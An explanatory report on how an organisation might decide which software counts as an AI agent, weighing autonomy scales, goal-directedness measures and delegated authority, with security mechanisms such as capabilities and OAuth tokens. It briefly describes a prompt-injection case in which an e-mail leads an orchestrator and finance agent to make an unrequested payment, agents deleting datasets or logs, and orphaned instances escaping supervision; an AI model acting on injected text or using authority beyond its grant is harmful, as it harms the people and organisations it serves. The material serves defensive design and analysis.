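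Reed and colleagues apply similar distinctions to regulation. When an AI system only analyses information and recommends an action, a person makes the final decision, at least in theory, and they see no change in who is responsible. A fully autonomous system can act on its decisions without approval. A system with solution autonomy but not goal autonomy, in their terms, can still surprise the organisation that runs it, because it can revise its method as new information arrives and recruit other AI systems to help. They also consider it less predictable than an employee. It may mistake a correlation for a cause, or its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's, a difference that is hard to detect.

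Whether a system has chosen a goal or only a means depends on how broad its instructions were. If the AI agent decided to look for errors in other claimants' records, it would be choosing a new goal if the office had told it to process one e-mail, but only a means if the office had told it to keep the records accurate.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do. The benefits office could run its AI agent at any of them:

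| Level | User's role | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A caseworker plans the work and asks the AI agent for help, such as a summary of an e-mail |
| 2 | Collaborator | The caseworker and the AI agent share out the tasks, and the caseworker can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI agent plans and does the work, and asks the caseworker for advice, such as which of two claimants wrote |
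| 4 | Approver | The AI agent involves the caseworker only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important change |
| 5 | Observer | The caseworker can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else |

These levels do not measure how good the software is. An excellent AI agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy if its task is easy. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the available tools, so a program that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy.

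*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds five levels of agency for regulated settings. The lowest covers software that only reasons about text someone has supplied. The highest covers actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and updates to authoritative records. Safin and Balta argue that people have less opportunity to correct errors when software is more autonomous, so an organisation that reduces supervision should usually restrict what the software can do. The office's AI agent instead combines high autonomy with high agency, because it can change the figure behind someone's next payment, often with no person involved. Safin and Balta consider that combination the hardest to deploy in practice.

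Suppose a caseworker approves every change during the first month, which puts the AI agent at level 4. A manager then removes the approval step to clear a backlog, and the agent moves to level 5, although its model, code, permissions and key have not changed. Safin and Balta treat approval steps as a way to adjust a system's autonomy, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting of the "harness", the software around the model, which can differ for each task and tool. Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment, so the same program can have different levels in two offices.

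Some organisations will plan such changes from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "graduated autonomy", in which developers and operators relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. If the office's register counted only highly autonomous software as agents, a reliable tool would eventually be reclassified as an agent because it had worked well.

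Five levels are also too few to describe the office's actual arrangement. The classifier refers some changes to a caseworker and allows the rest, and nobody approved the change to the wrong record. This arrangement is probably level 4 whether the classifier refers half of the changes or one in a thousand. Safin and Balta look at each step separately, which is more informative here because it distinguishes a checkpoint, where the system always stops, from an escalation, where it stops only under certain conditions.

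Feng and colleagues also allow an AI agent's user to be another AI system. If the orchestrator contained an LLM, it could count as the AI agent's user. If it then gave the agent frequent instructions, the agent would have low autonomy on this scale even if no people were in the building.

According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an AI agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates if caseworkers approve its proposals as a formality. The paper recommends checking for this with evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An organisation can also insert harmless test proposals that contain serious errors and see whether reviewers notice. The benefits office could do this fairly easily by adding a few proposals with wrong income figures to the caseworkers' queue and blocking them before they reach the database.

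### Attempts to measure autonomy

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored autonomy by reading source code, which is cheaper and safer than running an AI agent to see what it does. Three researchers rated each of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: its possible actions, the environment it ran in, how freely its agents interacted, how it involved people, and how well people could observe it.

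A single setting can change the rating for human involvement. Each AutoGen agent has a "human_input_mode" parameter. Set to "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. Set to "terminate", it consults the person only about when to stop, and set to "never", it does not wait for human input. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, and eight received it for their possible actions.

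The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most on how the agents interacted (0.67) and how the application involved people (0.65), and least on what actions the application could take (0.30). The low agreement on actions is a problem because a security team most needs to know what a program can do. Developers often add their own tools to the framework, which makes the possible actions hard to determine from the code.

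Cihon and colleagues also left open whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They could not tell without knowing which actions the approvals covered. An application can also keep a person in conversation with one agent while several others work out of sight.

Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how users and agents interact. They propose running an AI agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This seems to make the level depend on capability again. An excellent agent would succeed without help and be rated level 5, even if its developer meant it to wait for approval of every payment in real use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026),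 a compendium of definitions and metrics, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, a practice Feng and colleagues wanted to change.

The compendium also includes a scale that runs from AI as a "tool" at level 1 to AI as an "agent" at level 5. All five levels of Feng and colleagues' scale describe agents. Software that helps a caseworker on request would be a tool on the first scale and a level 1 agent on the second.

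Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a cut-off because they had to decide which products to include in a public database. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each product had to meet four criteria for agency, as well as others for its impact and availability:

- Autonomy: it operates at level 2 or above on the scale of Feng and colleagues.
- Goal complexity: it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a general description of the task.
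- Environmental interaction: it can write to a computer, not just read from it, and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The number of tool calls is easy to check but somewhat arbitrary, and the autonomy criterion is somewhat unclear. Staufer and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to do most tasks independently while relying on the user for critical decisions. But at level 2, the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together, which seems to involve the user in more than critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues also worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the products behaved.

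The office's AI agent would probably fail the generality criterion because it handles only one kind of case. The criterion makes sense for an index of general-purpose products, and Staufer and colleagues do not claim to define agents for everyone else. But it would work badly for the office's register, because a narrow AI agent can still reduce the wrong person's payment.

### The thermostat problem

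Goal-directedness seems more promising, because it should depend on the component itself and not on who supervises it. In 1996, the researchers Stan Franklin and Art Graesser collected existing definitions of an agent and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind. According to Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?*, they concluded that an agent senses and acts within an environment and pursues an agenda over time to affect the future. They acknowledged that this definition includes thermostats and bacteria.

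Bent would exclude the thermostat by requiring goals that adapt to the environment, planning over several steps, and an awareness of the environment that persists between interactions. The last requirement could also exclude the office's AI agent if it starts afresh with every e-mail. But the case database records everything the agent has changed, and someone could reasonably call that record its memory.

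The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which lets us discuss its goals without first settling what is inside it. His "physical stance" uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up instead. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. The intentional stance works much better for a program that plays the board game Go, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

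A thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to 20 degrees" are about equally simple, and both predict what it will do.

Under the intentional stance, whether a system has goals depends on the observer, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains. This is a serious drawback for an auditor. An engineer with the source code has less need to explain a program by its goals than a caseworker who sees only the results, so the two could classify the same program differently without either making a mistake.

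### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. An experimenter could in principle test whether a system meets this definition. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

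The test works as follows on a thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees:

1. The experimenter replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room.
2. The thermostat keeps its old rule. It switches the unit on in a cold room and makes the room colder. By this definition, the device is not an agent.
3. The experimenter then considers the designers as well. If they had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm.
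4. The rule would therefore have been different, so the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent when taken together.

The same reasoning applies to many programs trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by learning from rewards. The program's policy no longer changes after training, so the finished program is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

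The full procedure also identifies what a system is trying to achieve. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, going right gives it a 30% chance, and a mouse that has learned of the change will start going left. As a control, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because its choice affected whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent chooses optimally.

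An AI agent built on an LLM is harder to classify than a thermostat. The model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, which makes its policy look fixed too. But suppose the case database switches from monthly to weekly income and the new instructions appear in the agent's prompt. The agent will probably start converting the figures. This could be called a change of policy or the same policy with a different input. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions will have different consequences. An AI agent that does the same seems to have a good claim to pass the test.

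### Two ways to put a number on it

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a "device" if a direct rule from inputs to outputs explains it best, and an "agent" if a goal does. Both explanations start out equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules. Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the formula classified it as almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the path was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. The formula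 also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was an agent was 8%.

Kenton and colleagues criticise this approach because it relies only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also works poorly for systems that can do only a few things, because a description of their behaviour in terms of a goal cannot be much shorter than a direct description.

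MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(choice | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, n is the number of options, and p is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to the system's choice. Σ sums over the decisions in a task, and E is the average over what the system does. Each model achieves a given degree of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible. "Max" selects the degree of success that best predicts the system's choices, so a system can be goal-directed without being very good at reaching its goal.

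If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the best model gives an 80% probability that the mouse will go towards it. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guesses between two options, it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

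The maximum score depends on the number of options. A component that chooses one of a thousand records could score up to 6.9 on a single decision, and one that chooses between two labels could score at most 0.69. So the office could not set one minimum score for all its components and call everything above it an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one side. The score fell towards zero as they made the system's choices more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the system still performed perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. A component with an easy task might therefore appear barely goal-directed.

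### Where the system ends, and who can test it

These results all depend on what the tester includes. Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues also describe the "actor-critic" design, in which one part of a program chooses actions using another part's ratings of them. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals and a simpler one contains a single agent, though both models are accurate. When a person and a robot have the same goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. It might well do the same for the office's orchestrator, AI agent and classifier if they all served the goal of an accurate record.

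MEG has a similar weakness. Any system that behaves predictably can look perfectly goal-directed if the only outcome considered is its own behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring an LLM's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if nobody measures the outcome it really pursues. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the more basic possibility that behaviour cannot separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

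Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. They advise choosing variables that matter to people and that an experimenter can both measure and change. This gives the office some basis for choosing. It cares who gets paid and how much, and it could draw a boundary around anything that it can switch off or give a key to, which would exclude a design process. But the office would then be using its own administrative needs to decide what counts as one component, a decision it had hoped the test would help with.

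An auditor would also struggle to run the experiments. To test the AI agent, the auditor would have to change how the case database responds, let the AI agent learn of the change, and watch what it does over many cases. Nobody should do this with real claims. To test the process that created the AI agent, the auditor would need the supplier to retrain the model. MEG also requires being able to run alternative policies in the same environment, so the office's logs would not be enough.

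Kenton and colleagues suggest using simulations, where experiments are easy to run, and thought experiments. The office could copy its case system and fill it with invented claimants. That would be worth doing, although the AI agent might behave differently with real ones. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if they encounter different situations. The test by Orseau and colleagues needs only observed behaviour, but the tester must supply a list of possible goals and a model of the environment. This is much easier to do for four balloons than for a benefits office.

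For now, the causal test is probably more useful as a question for suppliers than as an audit. When a supplier can explain what the component would do if its outputs had different effects, the office will learn something about the risk, whether or not it ever calls the component an agent.

### How autonomy affects whom people blame

People may still rely on ideas of autonomy when they judge an incident, whether or not anyone can measure autonomy. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI system had each caused the loss and deserved blame.

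In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The average ratings were:

| Who chose what | AI, cause | User, cause | AI, blame | User, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking) | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

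Participants' ratings of the AI rose sharply when it chose the means but hardly changed when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in causal ratings between these last two versions. Reed and colleagues call these two kinds of choice solution autonomy and goal autonomy.

Autonomy may not be the whole explanation, however. The user ordered a crime in the first version but only asked for money in the second, so participants could have been responding to who intended to do something wrong. In an earlier experiment with the second version, 26% of participants' explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, and 20% mentioned autonomy.

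The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the instructions included the hacking, the person who carried them out received an average causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI in the same position. People evidently expect a person to refuse an order more than they expect software to.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. Participants considered the developer an important cause and gave the user a lower causal rating than before, while their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. The fifth experiment split the AI into an LLM that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78 and the LLM 69. The user's rating was 25, about half its level when the AI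 was a single system.

All five experiments used variations on one dramatic crime, and people may judge a real administrative error differently. Still, the last result suggests that readers may hold the benefits office's managers less responsible for the wrong payment if its report describes the separate roles of an orchestrator, an AI agent and a classifier than if it describes one case system. Naming a responsible person beside each component could help prevent that.

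## Does delegated authority draw a better line?

Delegated authority is easier to check than autonomy or goal-directedness, because an administrator can look up what a component is allowed to do. It also picks out simple programs that can cause serious damage. But it misses components that steer others without holding any permissions, and it can misclassify components when an organisation sets permissions carelessly.

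### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging information.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, and had the compiler record them in a file in a system directory called SYSX. To make this possible, it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
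3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

The compiler had no goals and made no choices, but it held authority from two sources. The customer let it write to the customer's files, and Tymshare let it write to SYSX. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

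The code for writing debugging information was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Refusing the name BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. Tymshare then let the compiler state which authority it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

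### Passing the permission with the name

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that some systems use instead of an access control list. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each customer would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability for that file, and so couldn't give the compiler one.

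Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this on Unix. A small launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never needs the file's name.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, although Lampson's access matrix can make them look like two ways of storing the same permissions. Hardy's story suggests that the difference matters in practice because, with a list, one party can name a file while the permission to use it comes from another.

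The AI agent at the benefits office changed the wrong record for a similar reason. The claimant's e-mail supplied a name, and the office supplied the permission to change income figures. The office could print a different reply address in each claimant's letters and have the mail system turn that address into a capability to change only that claimant's record. The agent might still misread the new income, but it could not write it to someone else's record. New applicants, who have no record yet, would need another method.

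SpruceID's recommendation for AI agents is similar to NIST's, and it lists distributing public benefits among the areas where agents' errors could be severe. Each agent would have a lasting identity and receive short-lived capabilities for particular tasks, all derived from a capability that a person or organisation holds. An agent that needed more would have to ask a person, or another agent that a person had authorised to decide. Retrofitting this to an old case system could be difficult. Hardy, whose company built an operating system around capabilities, warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

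### Confused deputies that read e-mail

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three ways AI agents differ from Hardy's compiler. Their decisions depend on a prompt and partly on chance. Their authority comes through a chain of people, companies and programs. The harmful request can arrive as text inside a document or e-mail instead of as an explicit command.

In its example, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator hands the job to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the finance agent's valid credential lets the payment through. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but cannot detect that a stranger's e-mail caused the request.

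*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that confused deputies also occur outside AI, but describes LLMs as particularly susceptible. Developers generally do not train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

A formal definition appears in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026). If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, an AI agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource and:

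(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The insider who had an update agent delete firewall logs took advantage of this gap.

Whether the wrong record fits this definition depends on who counts as the user. The AI agent was a confused deputy if the user was the applicant, who had no right to change another claimant's income, but not if the user was the office, which may change any record. The definition also assumes that the system has authenticated the user, which it cannot do from an ordinary e-mail. The office therefore has to decide whose authority its AI agent is using before it can tell whether the agent exceeded that authority.

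### Writing the delegation into a token

Existing standards can record that decision. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extend OAuth so that a program can trade one security token for another. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that carries information about identity and permissions. Suppose a caseworker asks the AI agent to update the income on one case. Leaving out some technical fields, the AI agent's token for the case database could look like this:

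```
{
  "aud": "case-database",
  "sub": "caseworker-17",
  "act": { "sub": "case-agent-1" },
  "scope": "case-4711.income.write",
  "exp": 1796467920
}
```

The "aud" field names the service that should accept the token. The outer "sub" is the caseworker the AI agent is acting for, and "act", short for "actor", identifies the AI agent. The "scope" field limits the token to one field of one case, and "exp" gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

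To get this token, the AI agent sends the authorisation server a token for the caseworker and another for itself. The caseworker's token may contain a field that specifies who can act for them. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the AI agent keeps its own identity while it represents the caseworker.

If the AI agent sends only the caseworker's token, the server can issue a token without the "act" field. This is impersonation, and the database cannot distinguish the agent from the caseworker. The server can still limit this token to one case or a few minutes, which makes it safer than a borrowed password.

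The token can also list earlier actors, such as an orchestrator that passed the work to the AI agent. However, Jones and colleagues do not allow the database to consider them when deciding whether to grant access. An investigator could see that the orchestrator was involved, but the database could not refuse a request for that reason.

In the benefits office, most e-mails arrive without any caseworker asking for anything. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, covers AI agents that start work on a schedule or in response to an event. In these cases, the token's "sub" field typically contains the agent's own identity, and there is no "act" field. The token would therefore show case-agent-1 as acting for itself, though all of its authority came from the office.

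*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would rule this out by requiring authority at every step to be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. The office could comply by putting a manager's name in the "sub" field. That would at least identify someone accountable for the AI agent, but a manager who approved its deployment in March did not authorise a particular change it made to a record in November.

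### Narrowing authority along a chain

Authority can also grow by accident as work passes between components. The finance agent in the earlier example could make a payment although the user had asked only for a summary. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft, describe a kind of token meant to prevent this inside one organisation's systems. In the benefits office, it could work as follows:

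1. An e-mail about a changed income arrives, and the orchestrator asks a central token service for a transaction token. The e-mail brings no token of its own, so the orchestrator vouches for the details, which the draft permits.
2. The service issues a signed token that lasts for minutes at most. It contains a unique transaction number, a narrow purpose such as "update income", and details that must stay the same throughout.
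3. The orchestrator passes the token to the AI agent, which passes it unchanged to the case database.
4. The database checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the requested change with the purpose and the details.

A component can ask the service for a replacement token. The replacement may permit fewer actions than the original but never more, and it must keep the same transaction number and subject. An AI agent with a token for updating income could not exchange it for one that changed bank details. It would still need its workload identity, because a transaction token does not prove who is presenting it.

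If the token contained the right record number from the start, the database could refuse a change to any other record. But in the benefits office, the AI agent does the matching, so nobody knows the number when the orchestrator requests the token. The service could add the number later, since a replacement token may include extra details. If the AI agent had picked the wrong person by then, the token would restrict changes to the wrong person's record.

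*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle with capabilities designed for LLM agents. Each capability limits the purpose, the operations, the kinds of data, where the data may go, and how many times an agent may delegate further. A component can narrow these limits when it passes work on, but it cannot widen them. A trusted program first translates the user's authorisation into a grant, so if it mistranslates the authorisation, every later limit will be based on the wrong grant.

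Withdrawing authority is harder than narrowing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a change of permissions should interrupt AI agents mid-task. But under OAuth token exchange, revoking the original token does not automatically revoke the one issued in return. If the office cancelled the caseworker's token, the AI agent's token might still work two minutes later.

Raut's proposal would also record how many AI agents have handled a transaction and, optionally, the lowest level of assurance among them. This is meant to stop "identity laundering", in which an unverified outside agent gets a trusted internal one to make its request. To apply these rules, the token service has to know which callers are agents. Raut leaves the method to each organisation, but suggests a registry or, failing that, local rules such as naming patterns. Under a naming rule, a component could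 count as an agent because it is called "case-agent-1". McGuinness (2026) likewise finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors by type.

### How organisations lose track of what they delegated

These mechanisms help only if organisations use them. NIST's 2026 post on agent identity, which draws on public comments about the concept paper, describes several common practices that defeat them.

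Sharing credentials with an AI agent leaves no record of the delegation. One convenient way to share them is to run the agent under an employee's account on the employee's own computer, where it impersonates the employee and has most of the same access. Organisations have even less control over consumers who give AI agents their passwords. NIST expects this to continue unless the secure method is also easy.

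Many AI agents exist only for a short task, but their keys, and the authority those keys grant, may remain valid long afterwards. One existing remedy ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Broad access gives an AI agent more authority than anyone meant to delegate, and moving to modern protocols does not automatically fix this. A conventional program with excessive permissions may never use most of them. But according to NIST, an AI agent with broad instructions may try many routes to its goal and use data or tools nobody expected it to use, in the worst case deleting entire datasets.

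When users approve requests out of habit, they create a record of delegation without making a real decision. An AI agent's requests can also be a risk, because some protocols let it ask the user for more information, and it could ask for a password. NIST mentions approving a plan of action in advance as one way to reduce the number of requests. The benefits office could approve a type of change once instead of approving every instance, but the approval would then cover cases that nobody had looked at.

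### Retained authority

All of these practices weaken someone's control over what a component does with its power. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, classifies AI agents by that control. The classification depends on whether anyone retains authority over how a program pursues its goal, not on whether the goal came from a user, the developers or the program itself.

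Ferreira calls the record of that authority a mandate, which a principal creates and can revoke. An agent with a mandate is "delegated", and one without is "autonomous". A self-driving car is therefore delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself. The same car would probably rank as highly autonomous on the scale by Feng and colleagues, which depends on how much the user has to do.

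Being able to switch a program off does not count as a mandate. For example, a supplier might host the office's AI agent and be able to shut it down, while the office decides what the agent may do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns about orphaned instances, which keep running after the component supervising them has stopped. If nobody still had the authority to redirect such an instance, it could become autonomous under Ferreira's definition through neglect, without any change to its code.

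However, retained authority does not show whether something is an agent at all. A thermostat has a minimal mandate, because the person who sets the temperature gives it a task and can change that task. Ferreira excludes it with a separate test that requires lasting intentions, perception of the situation, a judgement of what matters, a choice within limits, and learning from feedback. The thermostat only compares two temperatures, so Ferreira calls it a "delegated system".

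The office's AI agent might fail this test too. The test requires the judgement of what matters to draw on more than the current input, and text that a program merely retrieves does not count. An AI agent that starts afresh with every e-mail could therefore be classed with the thermostat, even though it can reduce someone's payment.

### Limits set down in advance

More practically, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers treat the limits of delegation like any other software requirement, instead of leaving them scattered among prompts and settings.

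Before building an AI agent, a team would record why a simpler design would not be enough. The six criteria include whether the steps are hard to predict, whether the work involves several systems, whether the team can contain the risk, and how much the AI agent must improve on the alternative. Arora and colleagues apply the criteria to a system that coordinates hospital discharges, which meets all six. Its target is at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the criteria, so they recommend an ordinary prompted model instead.

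If the team goes ahead, it writes a policy that divides the AI agent's actions into three tiers. The table shows some of the hospital's entries and what the benefits office might choose:

| Tier | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists | Read the application, look up earlier claims |
| May propose to a person | Discharge instructions | A change of income when two claimants share a name |
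| May never do | Sign discharge orders, change standing medication orders | Change bank details, close a claim |

The policy also covers what the AI agent may remember, when it must stop trying, and when it must hand over to a person. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested the approach on real systems. Their criteria disqualify agents whose actions are irreversible or high-stakes, so they might also rule out the office's AI agent in its present form. The hospital's system passes because a clinician must sign off on the result.

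A written policy would let the office check whether the permissions in its case database match what it meant to delegate. Without one, those permissions are the only evidence of what it meant, so if they are too broad, nobody can show that the AI agent exceeded its authority.

### Testing the criterion

Delegated authority is most useful as a criterion for routine programs. Most of the 2026 definitions of an AI agent would exclude the overnight script, but someone who tampered with it could change every claimant's payment. A register based on delegated authority would include the script, as it would have included Tymshare's compiler. The office could also build much of this register from its access control lists, without studying how each program behaves.

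But almost every running program has some permissions, so the office would still have to decide how much authority is enough. Otherwise it would be using the access-control test again.

A more serious problem is that a component can determine what happens without holding any relevant permission. Suppose the AI agent finds claimants with a conventional search program that can read names but change nothing. If the program always lists the oldest record first and the AI agent tends to take the first result, the program in effect determines whose income will change. The classifier has even less access, yet its label determines whether a proposal takes effect. Capabilities and transaction tokens would not reveal this influence, because the AI agent makes the change using authority it properly holds.

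The result also depends on how the office sets up its software's credentials. If case-agent-1 has its own key, the access list shows a component with the power to change incomes. If the agent uses a caseworker's login, the list shows only a caseworker. If all four components share an account called "case-system", the list shows one powerful program and no AI agent. The agent does the same work in all three cases, but sharing credentials makes it look like a tool, so an office that manages credentials badly could have fewer agents in its register.

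The office could avoid this by asking which changes a component can cause, no matter whose key it uses. An AI agent behind a shared account would then count, and so would the search program and the classifier. But the office could no longer rely on its access lists, because it would have to trace how each component's output affects the others. It would also need a rule for where to stop tracing, since an applicant's e-mail can cause a change too.

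## Is a filter an agent?

The three criteria give conflicting answers for filters, which let items through, block them or rank them. The benefits office's spam filter is highly autonomous, hardly goal-directed and has few permissions, yet it can stop an application before anyone at the office sees it. Courts and legislators have mostly asked what part a filter's output plays in a decision about a person, and which company or public body is responsible for it.

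A fixed blocklist, about the simplest kind of filter, rejects mail from any sender on a list an administrator typed in. A trained spam filter uses labelled examples to score messages it has never seen. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty in a ranking of job applicants has in effect rejected the rest, though the ranking itself blocks nobody. A credit score is a number that a company calculates about a person and sells to lenders, who decide what to do with it.

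### The spam filter and the three criteria

One simple kind of trained filter compares how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail, and multiplies the ratios. Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. An applicant's e-mail contains the words "urgent", "payment" and "bank". In the supplier's training data, these words are five, four and three times as common in spam as in genuine mail:

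odds of spam = 1 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60

Odds of 60 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. If the administrator has set the threshold at 95%, the application goes to quarantine. If the supplier had trained the filter on the office's own mail, "payment" and "bank" might have been only half as common in spam as in genuine messages, and "urgent" equally common in both. The odds would then be 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the filter would deliver the application. Real filters use many more signals, but their scores depend on the training data in the same way.

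The filter handles every message without human approval, so on the scale by Feng and colleagues, the mail administrator would be an observer, the user's role at the highest level of autonomy. The spam filter and the blocklist would therefore both rank above an AI agent whose changes a caseworker has to approve. The scale was meant for AI agents, so this isn't much of a criticism of it, but it does show that running unattended is, on its own, weak evidence that a system is an agent. The filter applies the same arithmetic to every message and cannot choose another method.

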